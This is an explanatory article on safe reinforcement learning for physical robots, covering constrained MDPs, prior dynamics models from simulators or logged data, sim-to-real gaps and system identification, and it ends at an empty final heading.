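# Simulation as the source of a safe prior model for reinforcement learning on physical robots

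## Why does a learning robot need a model before it starts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. For robots, most of this learning happens in a simulator or on recorded data, where a fall does no damage. On the physical robot, a bad trial can break the machine or hurt a bystander. A robot can avoid the worst trials only if it starts with some knowledge of how its body will respond. That knowledge usually comes from a simulator or from recordings of earlier runs on the real robot.

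A cart that has to stop in front of a wall is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, here the distance to the wall and the speed. The *action* is the brake command. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *dynamics* turn one state into the next:

next state = f(state, action) + noise

The noise covers whatever varies between two tries from the same state with the same action, such as grit under a wheel. Nobody knows the true f of a physical robot, so engineers use a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state in place of f and may be wrong. Doubt about f is called *epistemic uncertainty*. It comes from a lack of knowledge, so more measurements reduce it, but they don't remove the noise.

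### What "safe" means

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, say 1 for touching the wall and 0 otherwise, and the designer fixes a budget d. The task is to

maximise J_r(π, f) subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_r its expected total reward and J_c its expected total cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give one reason for keeping the two sums apart: the agent cannot then buy reward with harm. Both sums depend on f, so a policy is never safe in itself, only safe on particular dynamics.

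Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms solve this problem but may exceed the budget during learning. *Safe exploration* also requires every policy the robot runs while learning to stay within the budget, so that J_c(π_n, f) ≤ d for every episode n. An episode is one run from a starting state to a reset.

Even that requirement allows accidents, because it limits an average. If d = 0.05 for the cart, a policy that hits the wall in one run out of twenty meets the budget exactly. Over 1,000 training episodes with such policies, the expected number of collisions is 50, and the exploration still counts as safe by the definition throughout. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), ranks safety in three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and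 constraints that a method only encourages. It puts the expected-cost budget in the third level, the weakest.

If the cost counts the time steps spent in forbidden states, a budget on expected cost also limits the chance of an accident. The probability of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected count, an inequality used in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). But a low probability of collision does not guarantee a low expected cost. A cart that collides in 1% of its runs and then stays against the wall for 100 steps has an expected cost of 1, the same as a cart that touches the wall for one step in every run. Because the two limits are not equivalent, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) treats a cap on the probability of collision as a separate constraint.

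A limit on every state the robot passes through must hold in every run, apart from a small stated probability that the guarantee fails. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) use such limits in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, for instance to keep a drone clear of obstacles at every time step. They have to assume that the noise never exceeds a known size. Wendl and Vignola and their colleagues instead assume Gaussian noise, which has a tiny probability of producing a disturbance of any size. No controller can guarantee an absolute limit on the state under such noise, but a limit on the average still makes sense.

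### The circular problem

To explore safely, the cart has to predict which actions lead to the wall. It needs a model to make that prediction, but it gets the model by exploring. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a robot exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. One of their test problems is a hovering helicopter, and they warn that the textbook method of taking a random action every so often may crash it constantly.

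The cart could test its brakes on an open floor, but this assumes that the open floor is harmless and that the brakes work the same way near the wall as they do elsewhere. Both assumptions are claims about f made before the first trial, though such claims can be very modest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that lists safe exploration among its problems, remarks that a tiny bit of prior knowledge about tigers is enough to tell a safe option from a deadly one.

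With no prior claims at all, the outlook is bleak. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that explores enough to become optimal in any computable environment it might find itself in. They prove that such an agent must keep trying everything, and that with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach a state of destruction even if it tries. The proof needs one assumption about the world, that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. Robot engineers do not ask for optimality in every computable environment, so the theorem does not condemn their robots. It does show what they have to give up: the robot must rule out some environments before it starts. (Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, an agent that leaves the exploring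 to a mentor.)

Some robots have learned with very little prior knowledge. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes PILCO, an algorithm that needs no demonstrations, simulators or equations of motion. It starts with random control signals, fits a probabilistic dynamics model to the resulting data, improves the policy on that model, and repeats. Random commands are fine on a rig they cannot damage. But even PILCO has a prior. Its model predicts changes in the state, and far from any data the mean prediction is no change. For a cart rolling towards a wall, the model would predict that the cart gets no closer. The wide error band around the prediction keeps the method from treating this default as certain. The paper illustrates the need for such a band with a few observed transitions and several very different functions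 that all fit them. These functions diverge away from the data, so picking one means making arbitrary predictions with full confidence.

### The initial set of plausible models

Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. The formal answer is to keep all the functions that might be true, and to write the set down before the first trial. Wendl and colleagues, whose algorithm SOOPER learns online from such a starting point, define it as

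F₀ = all f with |f(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)| ≤ u(s, a) for every state s and action a.

Here μ₀ is the best-guess model and u is a bound on how wrong it may be. Together they form the *prior model*, and F₀ is the initial *set of plausible models*. The bound can vary with the state and action, so it can be tight where the robot rolls freely and loose where its wheels slip. A policy counts as safe only if it meets the constraint on every model in F₀. If one of these models describes the real robot correctly, the policy is safe on the real robot too, even if we don't know which model that is.

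The robot shrinks the set as it collects data online. After n episodes, it has a new best guess μ_n and an estimate σ_n of its epistemic uncertainty, and it keeps only the functions within β_n·σ_n of μ_n, where β_n is a safety multiplier. In Wendl and colleagues' version, it also excludes any function it ruled out in an earlier episode.

The safety guarantee depends on the model being *calibrated*. Ordinarily, this means that its error bounds contain the true value as often as stated. The safety proofs require the stronger condition that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f lies within the bounds at every state and action in every episode simultaneously. A model whose bounds hold at only 95% of states doesn't meet this condition, and the failure is especially dangerous if the other 5% are the states next to a wall.

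Both sources of prior knowledge fit the definition. A statistical model fitted to logged data supplies both a best guess and an uncertainty estimate. With a simulator, μ₀ is the simulator's prediction, and u has to bound the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between that prediction and what the robot does. Vignola and colleagues regard the two routes as interchangeable "as long as a meaningful bound on the discrepancy is available". That condition is demanding because u depends on how the real robot behaves, which can't be learned from any number of runs in that one simulator.

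They also need to assume that at least one policy stays below the budget, with some margin, on every member of F₀. A prior with too small a u may leave the real robot out of F₀, which voids the guarantee. If u is too large, F₀ may contain dynamics so bad that no policy is safe on all of them, and the robot cannot start.

### The braking cart in numbers

Let the cart approach the wall at 2 m/s. If the brakes act after a delay t and then slow the cart at a constant rate b, a cart with speed v stops within

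v·t + v²/(2b).

| Dynamics | Braking rate | Delay | Stopping distance from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (best guess) | 4 m/s² | none | 0.50 m |
| Real cart | 3 m/s² | 0.05 s | 0.77 m |
| Most favourable case in the prior | 5 m/s² | none | 0.40 m |
| Worst case in the prior | 2.5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 1.00 m |

A cart controlled using the best guess starts braking 0.50 m from the wall and hits it at about 1.3 m/s. The prior in the last two rows allows any braking rate from 2.5 to 5 m/s² and any delay up to 0.1 s. These ranges include the real cart's values, and stopping safely in every case they allow requires braking to start 1.0 m from the wall. The real cart then stops with 0.23 m to spare, a margin that better knowledge of its brakes would reduce.

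The prior in this example can easily be too narrow or too wide. If the engineer assumes braking of only 3.5 to 4.5 m/s² and no delay, the worst-case stopping distance is 0.57 m, and the cart hits the wall despite an apparent safety margin. If the engineer allows for braking as weak as 0.5 m/s², the worst case rises to 4.2 m, and no run at 2 m/s is permissible in a room 3 m long.

With a control step of 0.01 s, full braking reduces the speed by 0.04 m/s per step in the simulator and by 0.025 to 0.05 m/s in the carts of the prior. A bound u of 0.015 m/s on the error in the predicted speed covers that range. Because of the delay, the real cart may not slow down at all for the first 0.1 s after the command, so u must rise to 0.04 m/s during that time. The state must also include the time since the command, or the next state would no longer depend on the present state and action alone.

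### Three things a simulator can hand over

The first is the dynamics model itself, which for the cart is "4 m/s², no delay". Its advantage is that it can predict the results of actions nobody has tried yet. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100 training runs that start from such a model, on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. The team starts this way because it expects learning from scratch on the real system to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming". It then extracts a policy from the model.

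A simulator can also supply a policy directly, such as "brake at 1.0 m" for the cart. A policy cautious enough to serve as a fallback during later learning is a *policy prior*. In García and Fernández's method, the robot adds small random changes to a baseline policy and returns to that policy when it reaches an unfamiliar state. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) also begins with a safe policy, and enlarges the region known to be safe by collecting data inside it. However, a policy contains no record of the dynamics it is good for. The rule "brake at 1.0 m" is the same whether its designer checked it on one simulated cart or, as in domain randomization, trained it across many with different physical parameters. Mestres and colleagues ran simulation-trained policies on a humanoid and a small drone without further training on the hardware. Their safety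 theorem, though, covers the dynamics on which the policy trains, which in these experiments were the simulator's, and they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

A simulator can also supply a *safe set*, the states from which the robot can still avoid harm. For the cart under the prior above, the safe set requires a distance to the wall of at least 0.1·v + v²/5, which is 1.0 m at 2 m/s and 0.3 m at 1 m/s. The cart can take any action that keeps it in the set, so a safe set restricts learning less than a fixed policy does. Nobody can write such a formula for robots with many joints, so researchers instead train a *safety critic*, a function that estimates how dangerous an action is in a given state. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic on some tasks and used it to constrain learning on new ones.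 This led to substantially fewer falls and dropped objects, though only in simulation.

A learned critic comes without a guarantee. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares one with a filter that checks rollouts of a fallback policy. On the benchmark's simulated car, the rollout check is provably valid because a stationary car is known to be safe. The check still needs dynamics to run the rollout, so on hardware it depends on the model and its error bound.

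Some evidence from hardware suggests that a filter helps even if it is unproven. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a filter in simulation to correct a robot hand's actions when it was about to drop an object. On the real hand, with motion capture tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, the hand dropped objects far more often, and the filter cut drops from 88 to 46.

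## What does a simulator offer that logged data do not?

A simulator can predict the outcome of any action in any state, including crashes, while logs from the real robot cover only what it has already done. However, any of the simulator's predictions may be wrong, whereas the logs are accurate apart from sensor noise.

Suppose an engineer has recorded the braking cart many times at speeds up to 1 m/s. In the logs, the cart stops from 1 m/s in 0.22 m. The simulator, whose brakes are too strong and act too early, predicts 0.13 m. The logs contain no braking from 2 m/s, so a statistical model fitted to them can give only a wide error band at that speed. The simulator predicts 0.50 m, which is 0.27 m too short, and gives no error band.

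Most logs also contain few failures, because operators try to avoid them. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such imbalance in *FOSP*, a method that trains a safe policy on logs and then improves it on the robot. They varied the mix of safe and unsafe runs in the logs for a simulated navigation task. Logs weighted towards safe runs produced an aggressive policy that earned high reward but often broke the constraint, while logs weighted towards unsafe runs produced an overcautious one. They attribute this to the dynamics model, which predicts costs badly when fitted to unbalanced data. Logs of careful driving are therefore a poor basis for learning what to avoid, whereas in a simulator the engineer can crash the cart as often as needed to collect failures.

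### Penalties for leaving the data

A policy trained inside a learned model tends to drift towards the model's mistakes, because some of them look like high reward. Offline learning, which trains on logs alone with no new trials, has a standard defence. The historical example is MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), an algorithm that Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues presented in 2020. It lowers the reward wherever the dynamics model is uncertain:

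penalised reward = predicted reward − α · uncertainty

Cao and colleagues use a version of this in one of their comparison methods. They train several dynamics models on the same logs and use the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. The models agree where the logs are dense, because they all have to fit the same transitions, but they can disagree elsewhere. The spread therefore roughly measures distance from the data, and α sets how much extra reward justifies leaving the data.

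Disagreement among networks does not reveal a simulator's errors. If an engineer trained ten networks on unlimited simulated braking, all ten would agree on 4 m/s² at every speed, because the simulator can fill every gap with more data. The real brakes could still behave differently. When the model comes from a simulator, the penalty has to target states and actions where the physics is unreliable, meaning the simulated next state differs from the real one.

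Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, mention earlier work of this kind. Some of it uses domain classifiers, networks that distinguish simulated transitions from real ones, to reduce the learner's reward for transitions that look simulated. Other work uses penalties based on the gap between simulated and real dynamics. Both methods need real transitions for comparison, so they still require logs. An engineer without logs can vary the simulator's parameters and penalise actions whose outcomes depend on them, but this catches only errors in the parameters that the engineer thought to vary.

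### What each source costs

Collecting logs on a physical robot is risky. For the hardware experiment in FOSP, an operator steered a robot arm towards a target and past obstacles in 200 recorded runs, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them. Recording failures this way carries little risk when the obstacles are small blocks on a table, but 50 collisions with a full-sized excavator would be much more dangerous.

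Cao and colleagues trained a *world model* on these runs, a dynamics model that works on a compressed version of the camera image and also predicts reward and cost. After offline training, they gave the arm three tasks that were not in the logs, with new obstacle shapes, a new target shape or more obstacles. During fine-tuning on the robot, the offline policy stays frozen while a second policy learns. At each step, both policies propose an action and the algorithm picks one at random, favoring the one with higher expected reward and lower expected cost.

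| Unseen task | Collision rate before fine-tuning | During | After | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The improvement is clear, but the arm still hit an obstacle in 4 to 6 of the 20 tests per task after fine-tuning, even though the paper describes it as completing these tasks safely. The "during" column also matters for safe exploration, and the rate there was 40% or more. The simulated benchmarks looked much better, with an average final cost of 0.54 per episode, and they also had three times as many logged runs per task.

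A simulator mainly requires engineering time. For eight tasks with a robot hand, Yu and colleagues combined digital descriptions of the arm and the hand, scanned the objects with a phone or tablet app, edited some of the scans by hand, defined the joints of moving objects, and arranged the virtual scene to match the real one. After that, a single graphics processor could run up to 4,096 copies of the scene in parallel, and dropping a simulated object did no damage. The first run on the real robot still carries risk.

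A new robot has no logs, but its designers know its links and joints. Xie, Patil and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Parametrized Physical Models and Optimism-Driven Exploration*, built a dynamics model from this information. The number of links and the way they connect determine the terms in the model, and a least-squares fit supplies the coefficients once the robot has collected data. Their method learned standard benchmarks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, substantially faster than the best earlier methods. It is not safe, because it picks actions under an optimistic model, but a cautious learner could use the same equations.

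### Mixtures of the two

The simplest way to combine logs and simulation is to build the simulator from the logs. Egli and Hutter did this in 2022 for the arm of a hydraulic excavator by training a neural network on about 100 minutes of recorded motion. *Precision at Speed* (2026) uses that network to test learning algorithms, on the grounds that methods validated on it have transferred to the real machine. But a simulator built from logs has the same gaps as the logs. Nan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control via Online Learning*, report that the network becomes much less accurate at high speeds, where it had little training data.

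SCORE, a method from Yu and colleagues, starts with a *base policy* that imitates human demonstrations logged on the real robot. These logs supply the possible actions, and the method then improves the policy by trial and error in simulation.

One proof that unrestricted practice in a simulator can go wrong uses a world with five states. As an illustration, suppose these are a start, a goal, two states on a detour and one on a short cut, and that reaching the goal at step t earns 0.9^(t−1). In the simulator, the detour takes three steps and earns 0.81, while the short cut takes two and earns 0.90, so the best policy takes the short cut. In reality, the robot gets permanently stuck in the short-cut state and earns 0, while the detour still earns 0.81. More simulated training cannot fix this, because the policy is already optimal in the simulator. Adding a separate safety cost would not help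 either, unless the simulator also registered the harm.

The common remedy is to keep the new policy statistically close to the base policy, but this constraint can be too tight as well as too loose. In a second construction, the base policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0, and only actions of at least a* earn a reward, so any optimal policy has a mean action of at least a*. Yu and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. A policy within distance ε of the base policy has a mean action of at most ε. If ε is smaller than a*, the constraint rules out every optimal policy, even though the base policy sometimes takes actions that earn a reward.

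SCORE instead constrains the *support*, the set of actions that the base policy can produce in a given situation. Learning in simulation can change how often the robot takes each of these actions, but cannot add new ones. If the demonstrators never took the short cut, the policy can't learn it, however high its reward in simulation. The base policy is a network that turns random noise and an observation into an action. SCORE freezes this network and learns which noise to give it. The full version also adds a small correction to the resulting action, which can move the action slightly outside the support.

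The accompanying proof shows that the best policy found this way is also the best one within the base policy's support on the real robot. Its two main assumptions are that the simulator ranks all policies the robot can carry out in the same order as the real robot would, and that no reweighting of the base policy's actions leads to a situation that cannot occur on the real robot. Verifying the first assumption would require knowing a great deal about the sim-to-real gap. The support constraint also excludes nothing if the base policy is a normal distribution, as in the second construction, because a normal distribution gives every action some probability. On the robot, the method therefore depends on the trained network producing only actions that resemble the demonstrations.

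An action that is possible on the real robot can still be harmful. A policy that imitated all of FOSP's logs would give some probability to the actions that led to the 50 collisions in them. SCORE has no safety budget and relies on the simulated reward to steer the policy away from bad actions.

Yu and colleagues collected 890 demonstrations for the eight tasks, which include picking up a credit card and screwing in a light bulb. They tested each policy on hardware 8 to 24 times per task.

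| Method | Limit on simulated learning | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | no simulated learning | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | none | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | penalty for departing from the demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual-RL | small corrections to the base policy's action | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE, noise only | support of the base policy | 76.1% | 79.2% |
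| SCORE, full | support plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulated scenes vary more than the real ones, which is why some policies do better on the robot. FPO and RialTo improved greatly in simulation but did worse than the base policy on hardware. In the light bulb task, FPO succeeded in 99.8% of simulated runs but only 3 of 8 real ones, and it twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. In a ball-pushing task, RialTo dragged the robot's fingers along the table and damaged one of them. Yu and colleagues attribute SCORE's failures mostly to imprecise contact, such as a card slipping from a shelf. They report success rates but do not count harmful events, so the evidence on safety consists of incidents like these.

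The behavior covered by the logs still limits what SCORE can learn. For a cube-grasping task, Yu and colleagues added 40 demonstrations to a set of 70. SCORE reached 40% success when the added demonstrations were clean grasps and 100% when they showed recoveries from deliberate misses and drops, although the recovery demonstrations did not improve the base policy itself. A policy trained on grasping bottles could learn in simulation to pick up a carrot, with 67% success on the robot, but one trained on grasping cups could not because its demonstrations contained no pinching motion.

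### Learning without a simulator

Some robots have no good simulator to start from. Nan and colleagues point out that the fast simulators used in robot learning are built for rigid bodies with torque-controlled joints and barely support hydraulics, air pressure or soft materials. Specialised simulators can model these, but they run too slowly for training. Individual machines also differ, so logs from one excavator may not predict how another behaves.

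*Efficient model-based reinforcement learning for robot control via online optimization*, published online in *The International Journal of Robotics Research* in July 2026, presents an algorithm that starts with a random dynamics model and a random policy and learns both on the hardware. After each episode, the algorithm updates the model with the new transitions. It then uses the model's derivatives along the path the robot took to calculate how to change the policy, and it keeps that change small.

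In the 2025 preprint, the arm of a 12.5-ton excavator learned to follow a moving target from 2.5 hours of real data, with a mean error of 2.7 cm. In a faster test, the new controller reached 129 cm/s with a maximum error of 12.4 cm, while an older controller trained on Egli and Hutter's simulator reached 52.5 cm/s with a maximum error of 6.7 cm. The new controller's error was larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to its speed. When the team replaced a small rock in the gripper with a large one, the tracking error doubled, then returned to about its previous level within five episodes. A soft robot arm learned a similar task from about half an hour of motion.

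Nan and colleagues also explain why a fixed simulator can hold a learner back. They bound the *regret*, the total extra cost over T episodes compared with the best policy:

expected regret ≤ O(1/η) + O(ηT) + C·√(T · E[Σ‖δₜ‖²])

Here η is the step size of the policy updates, C is a constant, and δₜ is the error that the model causes in the policy gradient (the estimated direction of improvement) in episode t. With a suitable η, the first two terms grow only as √T. If the model's error stays constant, the third term grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average extra cost shrinks to zero. If the model keeps learning and its errors shrink toward zero fast enough, the third term also grows as √T. The derivation treats model learning and policy learning separately, but the paper acknowledges that each affects the other on a real robot.

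None of this makes the learning safe, because the cost function in these experiments measures tracking error and the problem has no separate safety constraint. The analysis also assumes that the robot stays stable under a random policy, which is plausible for a machine that friction brings to rest but false for a drone. Nan and colleagues did not need a simulator to train the final policy, but they tested the algorithm in Egli and Hutter's simulator before running it on the excavator.

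### When each source is the better choice

Logs are the better source when the physics is hard to write down, the new task is close to what was recorded, and the record is long, includes failures, and comes from the same robot or one known to behave like it. A simulator is better for a new robot, or when the dangerous states are too risky to visit on the real robot but involve physics that simulators model well. When good demonstrations and a usable simulator are both available, SCORE's results support combining them. Starting without either is reasonable only where random commands can do no harm.

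Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER can start from a simulator or logged data, but its safety guarantee needs the error bound u either way. Slow runs on an open floor would give the engineer a tight u for the cart at speeds up to 1 m/s. At 2 m/s, the engineer would have to base the bound on an argument about how brakes behave at higher speed, or on tests with enough room to stop in the worst case.

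## Where do simulated and physical dynamics differ, and how much of the difference can be fitted away?

The braking cart's simulator has two errors. Its braking rate is too high (4 m/s² instead of 3), which an engineer can correct by fitting the rate to recorded stops. It also omits the real cart's 0.05 s delay, which no braking rate can reproduce.

Fitting can still hide a missing effect such as delay. From 1 m/s, the real cart stops in 21.7 cm. A simulator without delay matches that figure if the engineer lowers its braking rate to 2.3 m/s², because the weaker braking makes up for the missing delay. From 2 m/s, the fitted simulator predicts 87 cm, which is 10 cm more than the cart needs and is wasteful but safe. From 0.5 m/s, it predicts 5.4 cm while the cart needs 6.7 cm, so a controller tuned on it would hit the wall at low speed. If the engineer adds a delay to the equations, it can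 be fitted too. How much of the gap fitting can remove therefore depends on which effects the equations include.

### Sources of the gap

Simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque (turning force) up to a fixed limit. Real motors fall short of the commanded torque when the demand is high. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, model the loss as

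actual torque = κ · tanh(commanded torque / κ)

The actual torque almost equals the commanded torque for small commands and levels off at κ for large ones. On the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, using separate values of κ for the hip, thigh and calf motors reduced the error of a forward jump by 45% and that of a turning jump by 24%. Using a plain scale factor instead, with actual torque = κ · commanded torque, was worse than adding no parameter and increased the two errors by 30% and 54%.

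Some limits on a robot's performance come from outside its motors. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) trained a running policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kg. It reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s on hardware, where the battery could not supply more than 32 A. Fitting the joints more carefully would not have predicted the lower speed. The simulator needed a battery model, which the paper leaves to future work.

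Joint friction has a part that grows with speed (viscous damping) and a roughly constant part that opposes any motion (Coulomb friction). On ANYmal, the fitted damping was about 5 N·m per rad/s. If that held up to the joints' top speed of 8.5 rad/s, damping would use up over 40 N·m of the 89 N·m maximum torque. Both parts would be easy to fit if friction didn't vary with load, but it does in real gearboxes.

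Backlash is the play between gear teeth. When the torque changes direction, the motor turns through the gap before the joint moves. Half a degree of play at a hip lets a foot 0.6 m away move by 5 mm. A model with only inertia, damping and friction terms cannot represent this gap, so fitting can only approximate its effect by adjusting those terms.

Commands also take time to pass through the computer, the network and the motor electronics. Bjelonic and colleagues found a delay of 7.5 ms on both ANYmal and a second robot, Tytan. At top speed, an ANYmal joint turns 3.7° in that time. A constant delay is easy to fit because it is a single number, but one that varies between commands would have to be modelled as random.

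A robot part's inertia can be far from its design value even when its mass is nearly right. The same team swung Tytan's thigh as a pendulum and measured an inertia of 0.079 ± 0.032 kg·m² about its centre of mass, 240% above the value of 0.023 from the design drawings. Even the low end of that range is twice the design value, yet the mass was only 4.5% off. Inertia also depends on how far the mass lies from the centre, so cables, screws and motors in slightly different places can change it a lot. These errors are wrong parameter values, which fitting handles well.

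Flexible parts are harder to fit. Rigid-body simulators treat links as rigid, but real links bend and vibrate, and ANYmal's drives contain springs between motor and joint. The fitted model in *Towards bridging the gap* has no term for elasticity, so it relies on the structure being stiff at the recorded frequencies, which for ANYmal go up to 2 Hz. Faster motion could excite vibrations that the simulator cannot reproduce.

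Simulators have to approximate contact. A rubber foot hitting the floor deforms, sticks and slips within milliseconds, but a simulator advances in fixed time steps. With a step of 5 ms, a foot coming down at 1 m/s travels 5 mm in one step. Some simulators let the foot sink slightly into the floor and push it out with a stiff spring; others solve for forces that prevent the overlap at each step. An engineer can fit the friction coefficient and the stiffness, but not the physics that the approximation leaves out.

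A comparison between simulators suggests how large such numerical differences can be. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recorded a simulated humanoid in one simulator, IsaacSim, and replayed the same actions in another, IsaacGym. For one-second motions, the body positions differed by 81 mm on average. Worn gears and noisy sensors did not contribute to this gap, but the test does not show how much of it came from contact.

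The robot also acts on measurements, not on its true state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that sensors differ in rate, noise and delay, and that an image may show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. Errors in the joint sensors are easier to correct. For Tytan, the fitted offsets between the measured and modelled joint angles were up to 0.028 rad (1.6°). Motor electronics also often smooth the speed signal, and a simple filter with a cutoff of 25 Hz delays it by about 6 ms. If the simulator leaves out that delay, the policy trains on more current speed readings than the robot will have.

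Temperature and wear change the parameters, because grease thins as it warms and gears loosen with use. Bjelonic and colleagues assume that temperature has little effect during a recording. They list temperature and ageing among their method's limitations but do not measure the effect. They suggest rescaling inertia and damping during operation to account for these changes. Without such updates, the fitted parameters describe the robot only as it was during the recording.

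### Why training in simulation finds the errors

One might expect small simulator errors to average out over a run. Training prevents this, because it compares huge numbers of policies by their simulated reward and keeps the best. Let J(π) be the real expected reward of policy π and e(π) the amount by which the simulator overestimates it. Training maximises

simulated reward = J(π) + e(π),

so a policy can win either by being good or by having a large e(π). Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner will, on average, look 2.5 points better than it is. With only two policies, the figure is 0.6. A more thorough search makes the overestimate worse.

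Not every simulator error does damage. If π̂ is the policy that wins in simulation and π* the best policy on the real robot, then π̂ scores at least as high as π* in simulation, and it follows that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*).

Simulator errors are harmful when they favour some behaviours over others. An error that is the same for all policies cancels out when the policies are compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulator that overestimates a humanoid's motor strength. Training then rewards a jump that works in simulation but fails on the real robot. The same error would barely affect slow walking.

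A safety limit makes the problem worse, since the best policy often lies at the limit. If the cart earns reward for reaching the wall quickly without touching it, training produces a policy that brakes at 0.50 m, which always crashes the real cart. A policy that starts braking at a random distance between 0.5 and 3 m would stop in time in about nine runs out of ten.

Correcting the simulator with a learned model does not always help. In one ASAP experiment, the team trained a network to correct IsaacGym's predicted next state to match IsaacSim's. On one-second motions, this reduced the position error from 81 to 68 mm. But after further training in the corrected simulator, the policies completed only 67% of the hardest motions in IsaacSim, while policies without the correction completed all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The network was more accurate on average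 over the recorded motions, but training took the policies beyond those motions.

### Fitting, step by step

*System identification* is the fitting of a model to recorded motion. *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) traces its use in robotics to early work by Atkeson and colleagues, who estimated the masses and inertias of a robot arm's links by regression. Regression works here because a rigid arm's torques are linear in these quantities. Contact, delay and torque limits break this linearity, and recent methods instead try many parameter values in parallel simulations.

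The method in *Towards bridging the gap*, called PACE, is a good example:

1. The engineer chooses the parameters. PACE fits four per joint (inertia, viscous damping, Coulomb friction and an angle offset) and one delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints has 49.
2. The robot moves while its joint sensors record. It hangs with its body fixed and its legs free, and all joints follow a wave whose frequency rises from 0.1 Hz to at most 10 Hz. A recording takes 20 to 60 seconds.
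3. The simulator replays the same commands in 4,096 copies of the robot, each with different parameters p.
4. Each copy receives a score for how far its joint angles q are from the recorded ones, averaged over the k time steps.
5. A search algorithm called CMA-ES draws new parameter values near the best-scoring ones, and the process repeats until the score stops improving. This takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

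The score in step 4 is the loss function:

loss(p) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖q_real,ᵢ − q_sim,ᵢ(p)‖²

PACE records the robot hanging in the air because the robot's sensors cannot measure the force of the ground on its feet. Also, when the legs carry the body, the body's inertia is 10 to 100 times that of the legs and drives, which would obscure the quantities of interest. But a recording made in the air contains no information about contact. PACE leaves the contact model unchanged and varies the ground friction during training.

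The fitted numbers are not always physical properties. On a single motor bolted to a bench, the fitted inertia agreed with the calculated value to within 2% without a load and 15% with an added weight. Switching on the motor's built-in friction compensation added 0.0081 kg·m² to the fitted inertia, although this extra inertia did not correspond to any part of the machine. It came from the software, whose effect was fitted as inertia because that was the closest available term. This does no harm as long as the software stays the same, so the paper recommends using identical settings for fitting and operation.

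Sobanbabu and colleagues use a loss that covers longer predictions. They cut the recordings into clips, start the simulator from the real state x at the beginning of each clip, and let it run on its own predictions from there:

loss(θ) = Σ_clips Σ_t ‖x_real − x_sim(θ)‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Both terms have weights, which are omitted here. The second term keeps the parameters θ near the initial guess θ₀ when the data contain little information about them. Short clips miss errors that build up slowly, while in long clips the simulation drifts so far that the comparison becomes unstable. Random clip lengths between 0.05 and 2 seconds gave better jumps than any fixed length the team tried.

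The usefulness of a fit also depends on how error is measured. *SimVLA* (2026) describes a fit for a robot arm whose policy commands the gripper's position, so the fit compares gripper position and orientation as well as joint angles. It accepts a set of parameters only if all three errors stay below their thresholds at every time step. For safety, this is more useful than a low average, which can hide a brief, large error. *X2Real* (2026) likewise combines average errors with the largest ones. It warns that the parameters that best match free motion may not be the best for handling objects, where impacts and unmeasured forces also affect the motion.

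### When different parameters fit equally well

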